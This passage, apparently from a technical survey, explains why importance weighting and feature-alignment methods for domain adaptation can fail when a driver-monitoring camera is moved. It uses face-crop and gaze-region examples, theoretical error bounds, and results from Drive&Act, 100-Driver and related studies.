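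Small shifts in many features can have the same effect as a large shift in one. If the features are independent, their mean squared weights multiply, so the squared distances add. A shift of 0.3 in one feature reduces the effective sample size by 9%. The same shift in 100 features gives a total squared distance of 9, as at $d=3$, and leaves an effective sample of 12 images. A network often has hundreds of features, and they are correlated, which can make the effective sample larger or smaller than this calculation gives.

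Computing the effective sample size from the weights can hide the problem. At $d=3$, the images that contribute most to the mean squared weight have feature values near 6, while the largest value among 100,000 source images is usually around 4.4. Those images are missing from the sample, so the computed figure is usually much higher than 12.

### Why two cameras are the extreme case

The fixed cabin background shows which camera took each frame, so a classifier that receives whole frames can separate source from target perfectly. The true weight of every source image is therefore zero, which leaves the weighted training set empty.

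In practice the classifier outputs tiny probabilities instead of exact zeros, and software that rescales the weights to average 1 will make them look plausible. The largest weights then go to images that the classifier rated slightly more likely to come from the new camera position, perhaps because glare washed out the rear window or a coat hid the headrest. Such details have no particular connection with how drivers look from that position.

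Without overlap, importance weighting is impossible, but adaptation by other means may still work. Johansson and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which the source is plain handwritten digits and the target is the same digits laid over colour photographs. The source contains no colour images, so there is no overlap. Earlier work had still reached more than 55% accuracy on the target by training on the source alone, and more than 80% by also using unlabelled target images. Training with target labels gave more than 95%.

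Face crops partly overlap. In the earlier example of cameras straight ahead and at the mirror, suppose the driver looks at the road 90% of the time and at each of the two mirrors 5% of the time.

| Angle of the face to the lens | Share of source crops | Share of target crops | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° left | 0% | 5% (left door mirror) | undefined |
| 40° left | 5% (left door mirror) | 90% (road) | 18 |
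| 0° | 90% (road) | 5% (rear-view mirror) | 0.056 |
| 40° right | 5% (rear-view mirror) | 0% | 0 |

After reweighting, the 100,000 source crops have an effective sample size of about 5,600. If the labels are angles relative to the line of sight, covariate shift is plausible, and reweighting works for the 95% of target crops that the source covers.

If the labels are regions of the vehicle, the weights are misleading. A model that makes no errors on the source camera has a weighted error of zero, whatever the weights. On the mirror camera, the same model mislabels every look at the road or the rear-view mirror, so it is wrong at least 95% of the time. Reweighting also makes the problem worse in training, because it multiplies by 18 the weight of the crops that teach the wrong label for the road.

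### Weights in deep networks

Even well-estimated weights may have little effect on a deep network. A network large enough to fit every training image can bring every loss close to zero, whatever its weight, so the weighted and unweighted objectives have the same solutions. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a network early in training but less as training continues. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales features inside the network. An engineer who relies on L2 regularisation therefore has to tune the strength of the penalty to get the effect the weights were meant to have.

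Wang, Chatterji and colleagues reply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) that the weights lose their influence because of the usual cross-entropy loss, not the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls off exponentially as the model grows more confident. In their experiments, the weights kept their influence when the loss fell off more slowly. But they only changed the frequencies of classes or subgroups already in the source data, so their results don't show whether reweighting helps with a camera whose images the source lacks.

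Weights matter more when a model is too small to fit everything, as a model on an in-car processor may be. Redko and colleagues describe a case with three kinds of input on a line, where the outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. A linear classifier can get at most two of the three right. The source contains all three equally often, but the target contains only the middle one and one of the outer two. Source labels alone aren't enough to tell which outer input the classifier should get right, but a few unlabelled target examples show which one occurs in the target.

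### The impossibility theorems

A cleverer method might use unlabelled target images in some way that needs no weights. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove limits that apply to every method that receives only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They consider three assumptions:

- *Covariate shift.*
- *Similar inputs.* Any two classifiers in the chosen class disagree with each other about as often on the source as on the target.
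- *Small joint error.* Some single classifier in the class has a low summed error on source and target.

Covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only one of the other two assumptions, similar inputs or a small joint error. For either pair, and for a broad range of classifier classes, there are source and target distributions on which every method can fail. For any method and any number of images, some labelling that satisfies both assumptions in the pair leads to a target error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least 50%. Similar inputs and a small joint error are sufficient together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

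Suppose source and target have no inputs in common, and imagine two worlds that differ only in that every target label is flipped. A method receives the same data in both worlds, so it has no basis for behaving differently. Whatever classifier it outputs, the target errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. To complete the argument, we still need to choose inputs for which both worlds satisfy the assumptions.

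In one example of covariate shift with a small joint error, each classifier labels a driver distracted when the head angle exceeds a threshold. The source contains attentive drivers at 0 to 20 degrees and distracted ones at 70 to 90 degrees, while the target contains only angles of 40 to 50 degrees. Thresholds at 30 and 60 degrees both fit the source perfectly, but the 30-degree threshold labels every target driver distracted and the 60-degree threshold labels every one attentive. Whichever threshold is correct makes no errors on either camera, so the joint error is zero either way.

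Ben-David and colleagues give an example of covariate shift with similar source and target inputs. They place points at regular intervals on a line, with odd-numbered points as the source, all labeled 0, and even-numbered points as the target, all labeled 1. The two sets interleave, so threshold classifiers can hardly distinguish their distributions, and closer spacing makes them even harder to distinguish. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both sets. Yet the best source classifier labels everything 0 and is wrong on nearly all of the target.

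A tiny amount of overlap doesn't solve the problem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving each missing point a tiny source probability would satisfy the overlap condition without changing the outcome. A few frames recorded after somebody knocked the source camera out of position would provide this kind of overlap.

They also show that reweighting can turn a perfect classifier into a useless one. Take inputs between 0 and 1, and classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Source inputs are spread evenly, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Unweighted training puts the threshold at 0.7, which is wrong only on the top tenth of the source. Reweighting counts only that top tenth, where the source labels are 1, and moves the threshold up to 1. If the target labels are also 1, reweighting cuts the target error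 from 100% to zero. If covariate shift fails and the target labels are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The training data are identical in the two cases. (Redko and colleagues print the harmful case with target label 1, but the errors they list for it fit only 0.)

### Assumptions that restore learnability

Later theorems show which extra assumptions help. One is a *bounded density ratio*: the source probability of any kind of input is at least some fraction $C$ of its target probability, so no weight exceeds $1/C$. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, show that this is still not enough in general. Their hardest case looks very easy. The ratio never exceeds 2, the inputs count as identical by the measure above, and the learner knows that the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Even so, to get an error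 below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the number of source and target images together must be at least

$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. If neighbouring inputs can have unrelated labels, the learner gains nothing until some target image coincides with a labelled source image, and the square root arises much as it does in the birthday problem. A 64-by-64 greyscale crop has about $10^{9864}$ possible values.

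*Smooth labels* rule out such erratic cases by limiting how fast the label can change as the input changes. If inputs have $k$ dimensions and $L$ is the limit on the rate of change, the minimum in the worst case becomes

$$\sqrt{(L+1)^{k}\,(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))}$$

With $L=2$ and 10% for both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this is about 46,000 images in 20 dimensions and 660 billion in 50.

When the ratio is bounded and the labels are smooth, the simple method of giving each target image the label of its nearest source image does come with a guarantee. Redko and colleagues give $(4L\sqrt{k}/(C\varepsilon\delta))^{k+1}$ as a sufficient number of source images. With $C=1/2$ and the other values as before, that is about 12 billion images in just two dimensions. Real problems are surely easier than this, but the guarantee doesn't help in planning a recording session.

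*Clusters* help more with the labels. Suppose that a gap separates inputs with different labels, and that the classifier class contains a perfect target classifier that respects the gap. One algorithm then divides the input space into small boxes, discards the source images in boxes that contain no target image, and trains on the rest. This is reweighting with weights of 0 and 1. The algorithm needs close to as many labelled images as ordinary learning, but the number of unlabelled target images it needs still grows exponentially with the dimension. Ben-David and Urner take this as proof that unlabelled target data help, and note that such data are often much cheaper than labels. For a car, these data are hours of driving video.

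A camera move satisfies these assumptions only in part:

- *Bounded density ratio.* Whole frames fail completely. Face crops fail at the angles that only the new camera records, and elsewhere the weights may be large, as with the 18 above.
- *Smooth labels.* Pixel values are a poor basis for smoothness, because a shift of a few pixels in the iris or eyelid can change the label while a large change in the background does not. Head and gaze angles are much better, except near the boundary between two regions.
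- *Clusters.* Drivers look at only a few places, which favours gaps between gaze regions. Drowsiness has no such gaps, since the eyelids pass through every position between open and closed.

Some evidence suggests that pre-trained features can supply the missing structure. Siry and colleagues labelled each target image by a vote of its 50 nearest source images in feature space. When the source was photographs of office objects from a single-lens reflex camera and the target was webcam pictures, the vote was 100% accurate, to the nearest percent, with features pre-trained on a large general image collection, and 49% accurate with features trained only on the source. However, an office object keeps the same label whichever camera is used, while similar face crops can belong to different gaze regions however good the features are. The results also varied a lot between tasks. With pre-training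 followed by training on the source, the vote was 84% accurate when the source was house numbers and the target was handwritten digits, but 23% accurate when the two were swapped.

### Bounds that count uncovered data

Johansson and colleagues give an error bound that uses weights where they are reliable and allows for the worst elsewhere. For a model with features $z$ and predictor $f$,

$$R_t\le \mathbb{E}_s\big[w_\kappa(z)\,\ell(f(z),y)\big]+M\,d_\kappa+\eta$$

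The weight $w_\kappa$ is the density ratio where the source density is at least a cutoff $\kappa$, and 1 elsewhere. The term $d_\kappa$ measures how much more probability the target has than the source in regions where the source density is below $\kappa$ and target images are more common than source images. $M$ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. The last term, $\eta$, is the error added by discarding information from the features, and measuring it requires target labels.

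In the face-crop example with angle labels, a cutoff of 1% gives $d_\kappa=0.05$, the share of target crops at 80 degrees left, but keeps the weight of 18. A cutoff of 6% removes that weight because only 5% of source crops are at 40 degrees left, but it raises $d_\kappa$ to 0.90. With whole frames, $d_\kappa$ is 1 and the bound on the error is 100% or more, which is uninformative.

The usual distances between data sets don't measure whether the source covers the target. Johansson and colleagues compare two artificial problems, only one of which has a source that covers the whole target. Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance many adaptation methods minimise, is smaller for the problem without full coverage. Their own measure, $d_\kappa$, is 0 with full coverage and 0.33 without.

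Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, derive a similar bound for a group of classifiers that vote. One version of it is

$$R_t\le \tfrac12 D_t+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_s[w^2]}\,\sqrt{J_s}+\eta_{\text{out}}$$

Here $R_t$ is the average target error of the voters, $D_t$ is how often two voters disagree on target images, which can be measured without labels, and $J_s$ is how often two voters are both wrong on source images. The term $\eta_{\text{out}}$ is at most the share of target data outside the source. The mean squared weight, which also determines the effective sample size, is about 16 for the face crops. If two voters disagree on 10% of target crops and are both wrong on 1% of source crops, the bound is $0.05+0.40+0.05$, or 50%.

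The 5% for uncovered crops could be the larger worry, because it is an average over all moments. In this example the driver looks away from the road only 10% of the time, and half of that time is spent looking to the far left, at angles the source camera never recorded. A model could misread every far-left glance and still have a total error of 5%.

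## Matching features between cameras without labels

Reweighting does not help with whole frames, because the cabin background shows which camera took each one. Feature alignment is meant to remove that difference. Engineers train a network to turn images from both cameras into *invariant features*, internal representations whose distribution is the same for source and target, and train a classifier on the labelled source features. They hope the classifier will also work on the target. Siry and colleagues call this the dominant approach to unsupervised domain adaptation. It is usually justified by an upper bound on the target error that has three terms. Alignment lowers the first two, but the training does not stop the third from rising.

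### The three-term bound

Shai Ben-David and co-authors published the bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). In the form that Johansson and colleagues give, every classifier $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$R_t(h)\le R_s(h)+d_{\mathcal H}+\lambda$$

- *Source error*, $R_s(h)$, is how often $h$ is wrong on the source camera. Labelled source images held back from training give an estimate.
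- *Divergence*, $d_{\mathcal H}=\max_{h,h'}\left|\Pr_s(h\neq h')-\Pr_t(h\neq h')\right|$, is the largest difference between how often two classifiers in the class disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. Estimating it takes only unlabelled images.
- *Joint error*, $\lambda=\min_{h}\,[R_s(h)+R_t(h)]$, is the lowest summed source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. Estimating it takes target labels, so an engineer who has none can only assume that it is small.

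To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches the joint error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target image, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_t(h)\le R_t(h^*)+\Pr_t(h\neq h^*)$. They disagree at most $d_{\mathcal H}$ more often on the target than on the source. Whenever they disagree on a source image, at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_s(h\neq h^*)\le R_s(h)+R_s(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

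The earlier face crops, from a camera straight ahead of the driver and one at the rear-view mirror, illustrate the bound's terms when the labels are regions of the vehicle. Suppose the driver looks at the left door mirror, the road and the rear-view mirror equally often. Frontal crops and crops at 40 degrees left then each make up a third of the images on each camera, and each kind means "road" on one camera and a mirror on the other. No classifier can label either kind correctly on both cameras, so the joint error is 67%. The divergence is 33%, because a third of each camera's crops have no counterpart on the other. For a classifier that is perfect on the source, the bound is 0% + 33% + 67%, or 100%, which no error rate can exceed anyway.

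If the driver looks at the road 90% of the time and at each mirror 5%, the joint error falls to 10%, because a classifier can label both ambiguous crops "road". But that classifier misses every look at the left door mirror on the source camera and every look at the rear-view mirror on the target camera. So a small joint error is weak evidence that a classifier can detect the states that matter when those states are rare.

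### Moment matching and adversarial training

Alignment methods train the feature extractor $\Psi$ and the classifier $f$ that uses its features $z$ on labelled source images and unlabelled target images to minimise

$$R_s(f\circ\Psi)+\alpha\, d\big(p_s(z),\,p_t(z)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much matching counts relative to source accuracy. The methods differ mainly in the distance $d$.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares how similar images are within each camera and across the two. It needs a kernel $k(z,z')$, a score for the similarity of two feature vectors:

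$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(z_s,z_s')]+\mathbb E[k(z_t,z_t')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(z_s,z_t)]$$

With the common Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z')=e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, the measured MMD is close to zero even when the cameras differ if the width $\sigma$ is far larger or far smaller than the distances between features. A width that is too large makes $k$ close to 1 for every pair, and one that is too small makes it close to 0 for almost every pair.

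CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares only how features vary together. For $k$ features with covariance matrices $C_s$ and $C_t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_s-C_t\rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries after this subtraction. It is cheap to compute and has no width to choose, but it misses a lot. If an eyelid feature forms two clusters on one camera, for open and closed eyes, and a single broad hump with the same variance on the other, the loss is zero.

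*Domain-adversarial neural networks* (DANN) use a second network to find differences. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe the method as a zero-sum game. A discriminator $c(z)$ outputs the probability that features came from the target camera, with the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dom}}=-\mathbb E_s[\log(1-c(z))]-\mathbb E_t[\log c(z)]$$

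Training adjusts the discriminator to lower this loss and the feature network to raise it. At the same time it lowers the classification loss $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ on the source labels. A *gradient reversal layer* between the features and the discriminator makes this possible in an ordinary training pass:

1. The feature network processes a batch of source and target images. The classifier receives the source features and the discriminator receives all of them. The reversal layer leaves the features unchanged.
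2. The software computes both losses and works backwards to find how each weight affects them. The classifier and discriminator update as usual.
3. The reversal layer multiplies the gradient of the discriminator's loss by $-\alpha$ before it reaches the feature network. With weights $\theta$ and step size $\eta$, that network's update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}}{\partial\theta}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

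If the features match exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, and its loss is $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. A discriminator that is too weak to find a remaining difference gives the same value. An engineer can check for this by freezing the features and training a stronger discriminator on them.

### Perfect alignment and total error

The joint error depends on the features, and none of these methods measures it. Fixing $\Psi$ restricts the classifiers to those that use its features. Johansson and colleagues prove that this restriction can never increase the divergence or reduce the joint error.

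Zhao and colleagues give an example in which matching features raises the joint error from zero to 100%. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere is right on every input. If the feature is $x+1$ for source inputs and $x-1$ for target inputs, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between the two distributions is zero. But label 1 now corresponds to features above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. For any given feature, a classifier's output is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier with no source error is wrong on every target input.

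Face crops can force the same result. In the example with three equally common gaze regions, a perfect source classifier needs different features for the crops at 40 degrees left, frontal and 40 degrees right. Two of the three target crops are identical to source crops, so they get the same features. The distributions can match only if the remaining target crop, at 80 degrees left, gets the feature for 40 degrees right. The classifier then gets every target prediction wrong, labelling the road as the left door mirror, the rear-view mirror as the road, and the left door mirror as the rear-view mirror. Alignment lowers the divergence from 33% to zero but raises the joint error from 67% to 100%.

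Given whole frames, the network can use the background to treat the two cameras differently. The three groups of target images can then pair with the three groups of source images in six ways. All six match perfectly, but only one is correct. If the driver looks at the road 90% of the time on both cameras, the road images can be paired by their frequency, but the two mirrors can still be swapped.

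Alignment also rewards the network for discarding information. Removing the background brings the two cameras' features closer together, but it also removes evidence of which camera took the picture. Johansson and colleagues point out that variables that differ between domains are often critical for prediction. Ideally the network would first use the background to convert the angle of the face into a direction relative to the vehicle, and only then discard the background. Training on the source labels doesn't teach it to do this, because with a single camera the face's angle to the lens is enough to predict them.

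A few labelled target frames help detect the problem. An engineer can freeze the features and train a new classifier on labels from both cameras. If that classifier does badly on frames it wasn't trained on, the features have probably lost or mixed up something the label depends on.

Even so, alignment often works. Siry and colleagues attribute much of its success to pre-training, data augmentation and network design, which can bring images of the same class together before alignment starts. They also suspect selective reporting, because papers often report adapting from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits but, they say, never the reverse. When they tried the reverse, DANN reached 15% accuracy, or 60% if they randomised the colours of the training digits and backgrounds. They also tested DANN on the earlier office-objects task, adapting from single-lens reflex to webcam pictures.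 DANN raised accuracy from 51% to 72% without pre-training but lowered it by 8 percentage points with pre-training, probably because the pre-trained features already matched the two cameras well.

### False alarms when distraction is rare

If the features have the same distribution on both cameras, a classifier that uses them must give each answer at the same rate on both. This causes errors when the label frequencies differ. In the earlier example, distraction makes up half of the staged source frames and 5% of real driving. A classifier that is perfect on the source detects distraction in half the source frames, so with exactly matched features it also does so in half of real driving. At most 5% of real frames can be correct detections, so at least 45% are false alarms. This means that at least 47% of safe frames trigger a false alarm, and at most one detection in ten is correct. The same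 errors would occur even if the camera had not moved, because the calculation depends only on the label frequencies.

A less accurate source classifier doesn't avoid the problem. If it flags a share $q$ of frames on both cameras, its source error is at least $|q-0.5|$ and its target error is at least $|q-0.05|$, so the two errors add up to at least 45%. When distraction is more common on the target, the errors are misses instead. If 5% of source frames and 15% of target frames show distraction, a perfect source classifier with matched features misses at least two-thirds of the distracted target frames.

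Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers inexact matching:

$$R_s+R_t\ge\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}\big(p_s(y),p_t(y)\big)-d_{JS}\big(p_s(z),p_t(z)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The inequality applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. For frequencies of 50% and 5% and exactly matched features, it gives a lower bound of only about 10%, so the direct count is much stronger. But the inequality shows that when label frequencies differ a lot, both errors can be small only if the features differ too.

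Siry and colleagues tested feature alignment with handwritten digits as both source and target, changing only the class frequencies. Each digit made up 10% of the source and between 5% and 20% of the target. A network without alignment was 99% accurate on the target, while DANN was 67% accurate. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digits with different class frequencies. Target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. An engineer without target labels would not see the peak and would not know when to stop training.

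### Matching class by class

One repair is to match the features within each class instead of overall. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the condition *generalised label shift*:

$$p_s(z\mid y)=p_t(z\mid y)$$

The label-shift assumption, applied to features, is that each class has the same feature distribution on both cameras, though its raw images may look quite different. If this assumption holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class.

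Nobody can check this condition without target labels. It does imply, however, that the target features have the same distribution as the source features after a correction for class frequency:

$$p_t(z)=\sum_y w_y\,p_s(z,y),\qquad w_y=\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore align the target with the reweighted source. In the example, distracted source frames get a weight of 0.1 and attentive ones get 1.9.

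They estimate the weights from the classifier's mistakes on the source and its answers on the target. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of distracted source frames and falsely fires on 10% of attentive ones. If it fires on 14% of target frames, the weights must satisfy

$$0.45\,w_{\text{dis}}+0.05\,w_{\text{att}}=0.14,\qquad 0.05\,w_{\text{dis}}+0.45\,w_{\text{att}}=0.86$$

The solution is 0.1 and 1.9, which gives the correct estimate of 5% for the share of distraction. Solving such equations directly can be unstable with limited data, so the published method finds the non-negative weights that come closest to satisfying them and updates those weights after each pass through the data.

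This works only if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake on both cameras. Suppose the new viewpoint raises the false alarm rate on attentive drivers from 10% to 30%. The classifier now fires on 33% of target frames, and the equations give a distraction share of 29% instead of the true 5%. The increase comes from the camera rather than from driver behaviour, so the method will align the features to the wrong proportions. Even with correct weights, matching the reweighted features is guaranteed to match the classes only if each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same on both cameras. The swapped mirrors violate this condition.

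In tests on standard image collections, class weights helped most when label frequencies differed a lot between source and target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source images in half the classes, which lowered DANN's accuracy on digits from 93% to 83%. Class weights raised it by about 9 percentage points. On the original collections, where class frequencies were closer, gains averaged 1 to 3 points. All these figures use the best test accuracy reached during training. Identifying that best result requires target labels, so a car maker without them should expect worse results.

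Another approach, conditional adversarial training (CDAN), gives the discriminator the classifier's prediction together with the features, so that it compares images with similar predictions. *Adaptive Distraction Recognition via Soft Prototype Learning and Probabilistic Label Alignment* (2024) applies a related idea to distracted drivers, aligning a representative feature vector for each class. Such methods rely on the initial target predictions being mostly right. If the classifier initially labels frontal faces "road" on the mirror camera, matching by predicted class reinforces the mistake. CDAN also needs the frequency correction, because it still matches how often each prediction occurs. In the digit test with reduced classes, the correction raised CDAN's accuracy from 88% to 93%.

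### Experiments with driver images

Some driver-monitoring studies change only the sensor, and others also change the camera position. In *Deep Classification-driven Domain Adaptation for Cross-Modal Driver Behavior Recognition*, Reiß, Roitberg and colleagues (2020) adapted an activity classifier from colour to near-infrared or depth video, using the Drive&Act dataset. They used labelled colour video of seven drivers and unlabelled target video of three others, then tested on another three. Their method aligns images as well as features. It translates a colour frame into an infrared one through a representation that both sensors share, while a discriminator compares the result with real infrared frames. Another loss penalises translations that change the predicted activity. The method then trains an infrared classifier on the translated frames, which keep their original labels.

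| Training and test | Accuracy, averaged over activities |
|---|---|
| Colour to colour | 67.8% |
| Colour to infrared, no adaptation | 15.6% |
| Greyscale to infrared, no adaptation | 17.2% |
| Colour to infrared, best translation | 29.3% |
| Colour to depth, no adaptation | 8.4% |
| Colour to depth, translation | 17.6% |

Adaptation nearly doubled the infrared score but recovered only about a quarter of the drop in performance. The researchers also tried translating infrared frames into colour for the original classifier. Without the training loss tied to activities, the shared-representation method scored 4.0%, barely above the 2.9% expected from guessing. In matching the look of the colour camera, it blurred the driver and removed detail needed to recognise the activity.

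Differences in class frequencies may also have hurt the results. Reiß and colleagues sampled source frames equally from all activities but sampled target frames as they occurred, so the discriminator compared sets with different proportions of each activity. They didn't measure the effect of this mismatch. They also don't state which camera positions supplied the videos.

Some studies with high scores don't change the camera angle. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) reports that an adaptation network by Wang and Wu reached 96.8% and 94.3% on two data sets of distracted drivers, up to 6.5% better than standard networks. But the two data sets had the same camera angle, sensor type and classes. *C-DIRA* (2025) uses adversarial training on one of these data sets, State Farm, but its domains are clusters of images that stand in for unseen drivers, so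 its results concern differences in appearance and surroundings more than changes in camera position.

The glance classifier of Banerjee and colleagues does include a change of camera position, with the highway data described earlier as the source and the parked-car data as the target. The network classifies glances into six regions and also reconstructs its input, the face and eye crops, from its features. Unlabelled target images can contribute to the reconstruction loss. Reconstruction discourages the network from discarding information, although some connections let image detail bypass the features.

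They also tested gradient reversal, with labels for all training images from both cameras. It scored an area under the ROC curve of 0.849 on the parked-car data and 0.939 on the highway data. Simply pooling the labelled images had given the 0.882 and 0.956 reported earlier. Matching the features therefore made both results worse, though a test with full labels doesn't show what alignment would do without them. The reconstruction loss was most useful when target labels were scarce:

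| Share of parked-car training images with labels | Pooled labels only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.882 | 0.877 |
| 50% | 0.877 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| 1% | 0.777 | 0.833 |

One per cent is still about 2,400 labelled images, and the experiment has no result for zero labelled images. The camera type, its position, the car and the driving conditions all changed together, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the viewpoint.

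Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci (2025), in *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System*, more clearly separate the effect of changing the sensor from the effect of moving it. Their full method, C2UDA, also trains on several labelled views, but one baseline only aligns unlabelled colour video with labelled infrared video from the same position. With one of their two networks, this raised activity recognition accuracy on colour video from 42% to 89%. On infrared video from a different position, accuracy was 22% before alignment and 21% after. These scores may overstate accuracy on new drivers, because Bhalla and colleagues don't say whether they kept training and test drivers separate. The unlabelled video came only from the original position, so the alignment loss never compared images from two viewpoints.

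## Learning view-independent features from one camera or several

There is little reason to expect features to work from two viewpoints if training never compares them. Developers can provide this comparison by recording the same drivers with several cameras at once, or they can use a network pre-trained on a huge image collection and hope it already works from new viewpoints. Researchers often call the result of either approach "view-invariant", but the term covers three claims of very different strength, and most published evidence supports only the weakest.

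### Three meanings of "view-invariant"

With the earlier notation, where camera $c$ records scene $s$ as the picture $g(s,c)$, features $\Psi$ are invariant over a set of cameras $\mathcal C$ if

$$\Psi(g(s,c))=\Psi(g(s,c'))\quad\text{for every scene } s \text{ and all } c,c'\in\mathcal C$$

The claims differ in what $\mathcal C$ contains:

- *The training cameras only.* Pictures of new drivers from the same camera positions are enough to test this.
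- *Positions between the training cameras as well.* The test is to leave out a camera that has training cameras on both sides.
- *Any camera.* At a minimum, the features have to work on a camera outside the range of the training cameras.

Training on several cameras only encourages the equation to hold at those cameras. The second claim also requires the features to change slowly as the camera moves. Suppose two training cameras are 60 cm apart, their features match, and each centimetre of movement changes the features by at most $L$. Halfway between them, the features have changed by at most $30L$, which is harmless if the classifier tolerates a change of that size. However, ordinary training doesn't keep $L$ small, and moving the camera a centimetre or two can hide a phone behind the rim of the steering wheel.

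The region "between" the training cameras is also narrow. A camera's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, and three training cameras span at most a triangle in that six-dimensional space. A new car's camera will almost certainly lie off the triangle, because it sits a little higher or is tilted differently.

### Drive&Act and 100-Driver

Most of the evidence comes from two public data sets. One of them, Drive&Act, contains 12 hours of video. *TransDARC* (2022), a study of driver-activity recognition, reports that its sensors were five infrared cameras around the cabin and a Kinect that added colour, depth and another infrared stream. The 34 activities are very unevenly represented. *A Comparative Analysis of Decision-Level Fusion for Multimodal Driver Behaviour Understanding* (2022) counts 19 examples of taking a laptop from a backpack and 2,797 of sitting still. A model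 can therefore score well overall but recognise rare activities poorly, so Ponbagavathi and colleagues use accuracy averaged over the classes as their main measure. The official splits use different drivers for training, validation and testing.

*100-Driver* (Wang, Li and colleagues) describes a larger set of 470,208 images showing 100 drivers in five vehicles, in colour by day and infrared by night. Its 22 classes are normal driving and 21 distractions, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 4.5%. During the drives, a safety officer called out behaviours in random order, and the drivers performed them in their own way. Annotators used timestamps to label the footage from all four cameras at once. An image can therefore be labelled as phone use even when the phone is hidden from that camera, unless the annotators removed the image because it looked very unlike its class.

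Cameras 1 to 4, all the same model, stand at the driver's front left, front, front right and right side, in that order. This layout makes the second and third claims easy to test separately. Leaving out camera 2 or 3 tests a position between the training cameras, and leaving out camera 1 or 4 tests one beyond them.

Wang and colleagues also report baseline scores on drivers the model hasn't seen. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 77.3% daytime accuracy when trained and tested on camera 4. On camera 2, it scored 68% after training on that camera and 50% after training on camera 1. The accuracy of the model trained on camera 1 fell further on cameras 3 and 4, as the angle from camera 1 grew.

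### One training view and a pre-trained network

A foundation model is a network pre-trained on a large, varied dataset so that other developers can reuse it. Ponbagavathi and colleagues tested two on Drive&Act: DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned from images and text. They froze each model and trained only a probe, a small add-on that combines the features of 16 frames and predicts the activity. All the training video came from the camera at the inner mirror.

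Their own method, T-MASK, hides the parts of the picture that don't move. The idea is that a seat or dashboard reveals where the camera is, while moving hands and objects reveal what the driver is doing. It works in three steps:

1. The frozen model divides each frame into patches and computes a feature vector for each patch.
2. For each patch position, the software sums the absolute differences between the vectors of consecutive frames.
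3. If the sum is below a threshold, the probe ignores that patch. The first frame always stays complete.

The sums for patches that barely change peak sharply at a low value, about 0.10 here. The researchers set the threshold a little above the peak, at 0.20, which hid about 19% of the patches. The table gives the results with DINOv2 and the best probe.

| Test camera | Distance from the training view | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy with masking |
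|---|---|---|---|
| Inner mirror (training view) | – | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| Steering wheel | 1.26 | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| A-pillar, driver's side | 1.82 | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| A-pillar, passenger's side | 1.86 | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| Ceiling | 3.28 | 17.3% | 19.5% |

Changing the view lowers performance by 47 to 61 percentage points, and masking the background recovers about two points at most. This is unsurprising, since masking doesn't change how a hand or a bottle looks from another side.

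Even the small gain is uncertain. Averaged over the new views, accuracy was 26.3% without masking and 27.5% with a threshold of 0.20. The four other thresholds tested lowered accuracy slightly, to between 25.4% and 26.1%. A developer could have picked 0.20 without labels from the new cameras, because it was also the best threshold on the training view. But the margins there were a few tenths of a point, and the published figures don't include any measure of variation between training runs.

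Masking by movement could also impair a drowsiness detector. A sleeping driver's eyes hardly change from frame to frame, so after the first frame the probe might ignore the patches that show them.

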